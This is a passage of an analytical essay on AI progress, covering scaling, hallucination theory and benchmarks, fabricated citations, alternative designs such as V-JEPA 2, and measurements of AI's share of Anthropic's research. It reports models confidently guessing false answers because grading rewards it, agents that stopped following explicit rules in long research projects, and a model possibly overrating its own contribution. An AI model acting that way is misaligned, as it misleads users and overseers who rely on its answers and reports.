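That comparison shows that methods improved, but not that size stopped mattering. Meta's Llama 3.1 models came out together in July 2024 and differ mainly in size. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 115, the 70-billion one 125 and the 405-billion one 129. The last step increased the parameters nearly sixfold but brought only about a third of the previous step's gain, and the margins of error for the two larger models overlap. Hooker seems to be right that returns to size alone have shrunk, but they have not disappeared among models of the same date, as the curves from Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

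These comparisons all rely on open-weight or older models because companies disclose so little about their record-setting ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and investment in pretraining, RL and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", like the small models that Chen and colleagues tested. If this unconfirmed description is right, a design change also contributed. METR was given access to examine the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026 and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data for the next twelve months, but according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

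The tests also distort the record. If a model has seen some of the questions, or its developer has built RL tasks that resemble them, its score rises and an analyst will mistake the effect of practice for a better algorithm. Kearns describes the reverse error in older open models, where size predicted scores so strongly that supposed measures of ability measured little more than size. An analyst could separate the causes by retraining a frontier model with one ingredient removed at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models. Only the companies could afford to do that, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

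## Hallucination: proofs, measurements and cases

GPT-4 still made things up, as Marcus had predicted, and hallucinations have persisted in every leading model since. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

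Many sceptics think that such errors result from the way LLMs work, and that only a different design could eliminate them. The theorems that seem to support this view each cover only models that meet certain conditions. A real system can often avoid meeting those conditions by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts that can't be deduced from a rule. One of their examples is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A model can't work out a fact like this if it hasn't seen it, whereas it can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair of numbers.

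Their result builds on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. If one more statement came from the same source, the chance that it would be about someone new is roughly 200 in 1,000. A model that imitates the source faithfully should therefore state a new person's birthday about 20% of the time. It has no way of knowing those dates, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be false. In general,

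hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as possible false statements outnumber true ones. Miscalibration is how far the model's output departs from the frequencies in real text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it.

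Good calibration leads to falsehoods only when a model has to state an uncertain answer as fact. For example, a model that gives every date a probability of 1 in 365 accurately represents its uncertainty, but any single date it picks will probably be wrong.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all these facts are true. They also assume that the model generates text without a prompt and that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest. Real training data is less clean, so real models may well do worse. Calibration is the assumption that developers can influence. Pretraining encourages it, because a model lowers its loss by matching the frequencies of real text, but later training can reward other things. Kalai and Vempala warn against taking their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

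The result also does not depend on writing one token at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a system that produced whole pages at once could have the same probabilities and would then make the same errors. The tendency towards falsehood comes from fitting a model to the distribution of text, and it would apply to any design trained to do that.

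### Telling valid answers from false ones

The 2025 paper extends this reasoning from one-off facts to errors in general by comparing writing with an easier task. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from valid text and half are random picks from all the plausible but false ones. A language model can take this test if we say that it accepts a statement whenever it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

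error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that accepts it writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each false statement the model accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to its error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test. A model can also make errors on the test by rejecting valid statements. If it is calibrated, it writes statements from below that threshold as often as they occur in real text. Few of these statements are valid, so most of the ones it writes are false.

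A model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will get at least about 20% of its own statements wrong. It can only guess at birthdays that never appeared in training, so it will misjudge about half of them in the test, and nearly all the birthdays of this kind that it writes will be false. By the same reasoning, spelling errors are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn.

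Some errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads tokens rather than letters. An added training stage was enough to fix this error in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spelled the word out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D.

The 2025 version covers prompts and allows the training text to contain plenty of "I don't know" answers, so cleaning up the data would not solve the problem by itself. But it still assumes calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it imitates human text very poorly. Developers can move a model part of the way in that direction after pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions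 before RL and less so afterwards.

Abstention can also mean leaving out valid statements, though. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a more sweeping claim, using the mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal method. The proof uses a table with a row for every model and a column for every possible question. It defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a variation,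 the true answer to the second question differs from the first two models' answers, the true answer to the third differs from the first three models' answers, and so on, which makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof treats a model as a computer program that answers every question. Each question has exactly one correct answer, and the model learns about these answers only from examples of questions and answers. The most important assumption is that the correct answers are chosen after the models' answers are known. The proof establishes that no model could be right in every conceivable world. It is little guide to how often a model is wrong in the actual world, where facts such as birthdays and court rulings don't depend on what a model would answer.

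Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for all computable models does not apply when a system can consult outside knowledge. They also list tasks that are too large to complete, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50, there are more than 10¹⁵ strings. A model would fail to write them all, but it could explain that the list is too long.

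Later papers disagree about what the diagonal argument means in practice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates it and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But an infinite number of errors doesn't imply that errors are common. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem and still argues that such errors can be rare enough not to matter.

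*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) tries to rule out abstention as a way to avoid hallucination. In its example, a model is asked for a grammatical sentence it can't generate, and the paper counts a refusal as failing the task. The refusal does fail the task, but it isn't a false statement, and no better response exists.

The diagonal argument is a poor reason to look for a new paradigm. Xu and colleagues stress that it holds for every architecture and training method, so it would also apply to LeCun's world models and anything else that runs on a computer.

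### How much the prompt leaves open

These proofs establish that errors must occur under certain conditions, but the diagonal ones don't predict how many to expect on a given task. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a measure of this, the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, measured in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input X removes. Suppose a user asks when the next train leaves without naming the station, and there are four equally likely stations with different timetables. The uncertainty is 2 bits. If the prompt rules out two of the stations, it removes 1 of the 2 bits, so the ceiling is 0.5. If the user names the station, the ceiling is 1. Majumdar proves that no model, whatever its size or design, can carry more information about the right output than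 the ceiling allows.

Majumdar divides the remaining gap into two parts. One is missing information, such as the name of the station, which search tools, examples in the prompt or questions to the user can supply. The other is subjective and cannot be closed, as when readers disagree about which ending suits a story.

For factual questions, the theorem is nearly a truism, since nobody can reliably answer a question that depends on information they don't have. It is useful for separating errors that more context would fix from those that require a better model. It doesn't imply that a model must state falsehoods, because a model could serve the user well by asking which station they meant. A low ceiling for fiction doesn't limit truthfulness either.

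### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs concerns the length of their answers. If each step has a probability e of an error that ruins the answer, and these errors are independent, an answer of n steps comes out right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With a per-step error rate e of 1%, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. The arithmetic is right, and a person who made errors at this rate and never noticed them would fail just as often.

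OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, solved far more competition problems when it wrote longer chains of thought. This conflicts with the simplest version of the argument, which treats every token as a step and so implies that extra tokens only add risk. Under that formula, a model that gets half of its 10,000-token solutions right could make a fatal error in only about one token in 14,000. Either fatal errors are extremely rare or the model repairs many of its mistakes before it gives a final answer.

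Self-correction lets a model complete longer tasks, but its success rate still falls as the number of steps grows. If a model with a 1% error rate per step notices and fixes 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps successfully 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps its success rate is 37%, about the same as at 100 steps without self-correction.

Outside checks can raise the success rate. Suppose software tests the work on a 100-step task after every ten steps and gives the model up to three attempts at each ten-step block. If each attempt succeeds about 90% of the time, all three fail about 0.1% of the time, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. This assumes that the test catches every error and that later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first.

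Both assumptions can fail when errors are correlated. A model that has misinterpreted an instruction will probably misinterpret it again, and will find nothing wrong when it checks its work. But correlation also makes the success rate on the first attempt higher than LeCun's formula suggests. Suppose a model makes no errors on 95% of tasks, but misinterprets something in the other 5% and errs at 20% of the steps in those tasks. Its average error rate is still 1% a step, yet it completes about 95% of 100-step tasks. If it retries the tasks it failed, it will almost certainly fail again.

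Majumdar gives a more careful version of the argument, based on how strongly the parts of an output depend on each other. In computer code most dependencies are local, so an early mistake mainly affects nearby lines. In a poem they run throughout, so one bad choice can spoil the whole. Assuming that damage spreads in proportion to these dependencies, Majumdar proves that early errors force an additional exponential decline for outputs like the poem, though the bound for code also permits an exponential decline. The proof also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error unless an outside checker replaces the faulty text. This excludes self-correction in a chain of thought, where a wrong turn does no harm if the final answer is right.

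Language models fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, as METR's time horizons show. That is a reason to build in checks, which work with current models wherever someone can write a good test.

### Why guessing pays

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers and leaderboards grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

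They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer then expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points from giving it, and zero from abstaining. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. A model that developers select for its scores will learn to give the answer in the second case and could learn to withhold it in the first. For any value of t, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t.

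This account is plausible, but it comes mainly from researchers at OpenAI, and it shifts some of the responsibility from companies to the people who write benchmarks. A developer can penalise false answers in its own training regardless of how leaderboards are scored. Some evidently have, because models with similar knowledge differ greatly in how often they guess.

Leaderboards have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis added a test of whether models can recall facts without guessing to version 4.0 of its main index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It was one of ten tests, which may be too small a share to matter. GPT-5.5 later topped the index although it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

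### Right, wrong and unanswered

A useful measurement should report separately how often a model is right, wrong or abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained much more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's because accuracy counts only right answers and treats errors and abstentions alike.

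Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA to test a simple remedy on four models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of their paper in *Nature*. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores, so they may be off by a point.

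| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and a third of those from Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer twice, and retrying can't catch correlated errors like these.

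Kalai and colleagues also told the models how they would grade them. When the penalty for a wrong answer was one point, this information alone raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models can therefore adjust how much they guess when they know the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models were still far too confident, despite clear instructions. Without the check, they scored below zero and would have done better to abstain from every question.

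AA-Omniscience, a harder test from Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic used the same kind of score in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.6. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

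The next table breaks down the results of five models. The accuracy figures for the first three come from copies of the leaderboard from April and August 2026, and those for the last two come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision. The revision dropped questions that most models had come to answer correctly, so its results are not comparable with the older ones. The other figures are calculated from the published scores.

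| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | old | 56% | 43% | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | old | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | old | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | new | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | new | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

From Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the share of right answers rose by 9 percentage points and the share of wrong ones fell by 21. More than two-thirds of the improvement in net score therefore came from fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors, because it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer. A hospital might prefer Carbon for that reason, though Fable 5.1 might be more useful to someone collecting ideas to check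 later.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%, although it gets only 22% of all the questions wrong. On the old question set, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't have known many of the answers and must have declined to answer nearly all the other questions. This result fits the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the 2025 paper, that avoiding hallucination doesn't require a large model, but it also shows that a low rate doesn't make a model useful.

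### What search can fix

A model that can look things up has less need to guess. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA, compared with 38% for GPT-4o alone. SimpleQA suits search particularly well because each question has a single answer that can be confirmed from web pages. Search would help much less with an obscure question about a company's internal rules.

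Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that search also leaves the incentive to guess in place, because ordinary grading still rewards an invented answer when a search finds nothing convincing. Search may not help with calculation errors, or with statements that contradict a document the user supplied. It can also introduce errors if the pages it finds are wrong, a growing concern as machine-written text spreads online.

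A second model can check the first one's answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on details of his own life, which he could verify himself. Models acting as judges recognised known falsehoods with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means catching every falsehood with no false alarms. One person's biography is a narrow test, but the result suggests that models can be much better at spotting a false claim than at avoiding one.

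### Fabricated citations

The most publicly embarrassing errors have been references to works that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala mention that a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases, which the lawyers had believed were real. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred such incidents from courts around the world in a public database.

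Scientists have also cited works that don't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed about 100 invented references in 51 of them, or roughly 1% of the papers. If the average paper cites 40 works, the invented references make up about one in 2,000.

Neither count gives the rate at which models invent references. Calculating it requires knowing how many references authors took from a model and how many false ones they removed before submitting. Charlotin's database contains only the cases that a judge or opponent noticed and a court put on record. As lawyers and judges learn what to look for, the count will rise even if the models don't change. It can also rise while the models improve. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and the error rate fell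 by 80%, the number of incidents would still double.

The cases show that some professionals submit a model's output without checking it, even when they can lose money or their reputation over a false statement. A better model could make this worse for a while, since people check less when errors are rare.

The theory of one-off facts does not predict invented citations. Authors want people to find their work, so most publications appear in many places, including bibliographies and personal web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate citations. The more likely cause is that neural networks store exact titles less well than databases do. The request can also lead to an invented citation. A lawyer who asks for a ruling that supports a client's position may be asking for something that doesn't exist, and a model that has learned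 to always answer will invent one.

Fabricated citations are among the easiest hallucinations to prevent, because software can look up each reference and reject those it can't find. A real case that doesn't support the claim a lawyer cites it for is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

### Prediction, incentives or missing knowledge

Pretraining explains where the errors come from, and gaps in knowledge explain which questions models get wrong, but neither explains why a finished model states a guess as fact. After pretraining, companies already train their models to depart from the patterns of ordinary text in many ways, and they could train them to abstain more. The contrast between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that how often a model guesses depends largely on what its developer rewards. Incentives therefore look like the main reason hallucination remains as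 common as it is.

Another reason is that a model can abstain at the right moments only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. The four models that scored below zero under heavy penalties had been told the rules and still misjudged their own reliability. Training may improve that judgement, but nobody has shown how far. Until it does, lower error rates will come with fewer right answers, as they did for all four models on SimpleQA.

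A model with more knowledge could abstain less often, but it would still have to abstain sometimes. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search. This would also be true of a new design. One with a more exact memory might invent fewer citations, and one that learned continually might have fewer gaps about recent events, but either would still have to detect when it lacked an answer.

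The remedies that have worked so far, including RL, search, repeated answers and separate checkers, all keep the underlying network, so hallucination is weak evidence that progress requires a different design. It is a stronger reason to doubt that current models can work unsupervised in law or medicine, where even Carbon's 7% rate of wrong answers would be far too high.

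## Experiments with other designs, and AI systems as researchers

Hallucination gives little reason to replace the language model, so the case for a different design depends on other weaknesses. Sceptics usually argue that models need too many examples, stop learning once training ends, and can't predict what an action will do. Researchers have built systems meant to address these weaknesses, and a few have beaten language models at particular tasks. Current models might also help invent the design that replaces them.

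### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as many. The magazine Transformer makes a similar comparison for driving. Its writer qualified for a licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation.

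Both comparisons are biased in the human's favor. A learner driver has already spent more than fifteen years watching things move, and Waymo has to meet a higher standard than a teenager taking a test. The gap in sample efficiency is large when a model learns from scratch, but much less clear when it adapts to something new after pretraining. A pretrained language model can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3.

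### Learning after training

Sara Hooker now runs Adaption Labs, a company that wants models to keep learning after release. In The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* (2026), she distinguishes continual learning from putting a long history into the prompt, which leaves the model's lasting behaviour unchanged. She says what developers now call continual learning is mostly expensive retraining on more data.

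The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material shifts parameters that the network needed for older tasks, so it gets worse at those tasks. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but they then have to store the old data and keep paying to train on it. Google DeepMind researchers proposed another remedy in 2017, called elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

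L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is a parameter and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on that parameter, and λ sets how strongly the old values are protected. Training can change unimportant parameters freely, but changing important ones adds a penalty to the loss. This method helped a small network learn a series of Atari games, but each protected task leaves fewer parameters free to change for the next.

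In 2025, researchers at MIT tried a method called SEAL on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model read a passage, wrote its own study notes, and trained on them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the notes that led to better answers. The model's accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%, while training on the passage alone barely helped. But as the model trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

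Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that saved notes and long prompts can replace lasting learning for many purposes. They work less well over longer periods. In an experiment with six-day research projects, described below, agents stopped following explicit rules in their instructions about how to divide their time. Nobody has shown a language model that builds up skill over months as an employee does, so continual learning is the best supported of the three gaps.

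### Predicting the results of actions

A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, so it reads about far more actions than it takes. *Transformer* points out that models can't drive even though they have read a great deal about driving. World-model researchers think a system has to learn how actions change an environment before it can plan reliably.

Language models do acquire some of this knowledge. Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan its moves, and a coding agent has to anticipate what its changes to a program will do. In both cases the model receives the situation as text or simple grids and can often test a guess easily. The evidence for a gap is stronger in the physical world, which most of LeCun's published results are about.

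### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A generative video model learns by predicting the pixels of missing frames, including unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of those frames instead, so it can ignore the leaves and track a moving car. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a shift from generative to predictive learning.

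Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper from Meta with LeCun among its authors, built the largest published test of the idea at that time. In training, software hides patches of a video clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of the hidden patches. In simplified form, training minimises

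‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. An encoder that gave every video the same representation would make this error zero and be useless. To prevent that, the targets come from Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

The encoder had up to a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then froze it and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. This predictor takes the current frame and a proposed movement and estimates the representation of the next frame.

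The system plans from a picture of the goal. It tries out 800 possible movements in its model, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal, samples new movements around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted for planning. The Cosmos results come from the second laboratory only.

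| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | not reported |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes even though it evaluated only a tenth as many possibilities. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting every visual detail wastes computation. Octo had started from more than a million robot recordings, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's second stage.

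The tasks were easy by human standards, and the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 a lot of help. For picking up and placing an object, it received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. V-JEPA 2's prediction errors build up over long sequences, which is the same problem LeCun raises against language models, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. It also learned from a lot of experience overall, using about 60 times as many hours of video as the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake.

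The most direct comparison with language models is in predicting what a person in a kitchen will do one second later. The best version of V-JEPA 2 had the right action among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action. PlausiVL, a 2024 system built on a language model, with 8 billion parameters in total, scored 27.6%. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, scored 32.7%. So the design has an advantage on this task over language models of that size and period, but the comparison doesn't include any model close to the current frontier.

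V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers. The system differs from language models in its training objective and data, but it also improves with scale. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its score on the kitchen test by 5.3 points. Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among 8-billion-parameter systems on several tests of answering questions about video. A successful JEPA might therefore become a component of a larger system that includes a language model, which is closer to what Hassabis expects than to LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end.

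### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of reinforcement learning, objects that a model trained to imitate text has no goal in the world and no way to discover that it was wrong. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from long streams of its own experience, with rewards from the environment instead of from human judges.

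The method Sutton developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, temporal-difference learning, shows how this can work without a teacher. The learner keeps an estimate V of how good each situation is. After moving from situation s to s′ and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and one move later at 40%. With α at 0.1 and no discount, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58%, so it learns before the game is over.

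Silver's team used related methods in AlphaGo Zero (2017), which was given only the rules of Go. After three days and nearly five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. MuZero (2019) was not given even the rules. It learned a model of how moves change the game, and matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, a 2021 descendant called EfficientZero had a median score slightly above that of human testers. In games, learned world models have closed much of the gap with humans in sample efficiency.

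Games, though, have exact scores, and a program can play them millions of times without consequences. Neither is true of a company's strategy or a medical treatment. Silver's most ambitious system for a less restricted subject, AlphaProof, began with a pretrained language model. It first learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more through RL, with software to check each one. This closely resembles how developers now train reasoning models. The remaining disagreement is whether a system should begin by imitating people. No published system that learned only from its own experience has been as broadly useful as a language model.

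### Networks joined to symbolic reasoning

Other researchers want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules and every step can be checked. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for example, a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from a geometry problem's diagram. If that isn't enough for a proof, a small transformer suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. The transformer was trained on 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs.

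AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while its symbolic engine alone solved 14 and GPT-4 solved none. The advantage came from combining a neural network with the engine, since the network supplied guesses that the engine's rules could not generate and the engine rejected the bad ones.

Language models caught up quickly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, within the contest's four and a half hours. The two contests had different problems, but the later system was clearly more general. Symbolic checking is still valuable because it can guarantee that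 a proof is correct, and a language model can use a proof checker as a tool without a change to its own design.

### Companies and their results

Several leading critics of scaling have founded companies, but investors' interest in them is weak evidence that the designs work. LeCun's AMI Labs aims to build world models that predict the results of actions beyond physical ones, for example in business planning. It has raised $1 billion, but the robot experiments come from LeCun's time at Meta. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025 without describing its method publicly.

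Adaption Labs has been more open about its aims. Hooker wants models that adapt as soon as a user gives feedback and use less computation on easy questions. They would do this partly by changing their parameters or how they choose words, without a full training run. She gave no test results in the interview. She also called the transformer "dead", which is hard to reconcile with the record of 2026.

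Large developers also work on alternatives. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for very large world models, and developers already use world models to train driverless cars. If one of these designs outperforms language models, the companies with the most computation will probably be able to adopt it.

### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's part in its research. It rates tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads". Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

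These figures depend on Claude's judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A model may overrate its own contribution, and a count of tasks doesn't show which ones mattered most.

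Less than a week later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. It also said the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. The lack of a doubling is compatible with Claude doing 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Work that AI helps with also gets faster, but people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

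Anthropic cited outside testing in support. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tried it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

A more thorough METR investigation has since raised the estimate. From August to October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

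According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is below the doubling Anthropic had ruled out in September, though the interval extends well above it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

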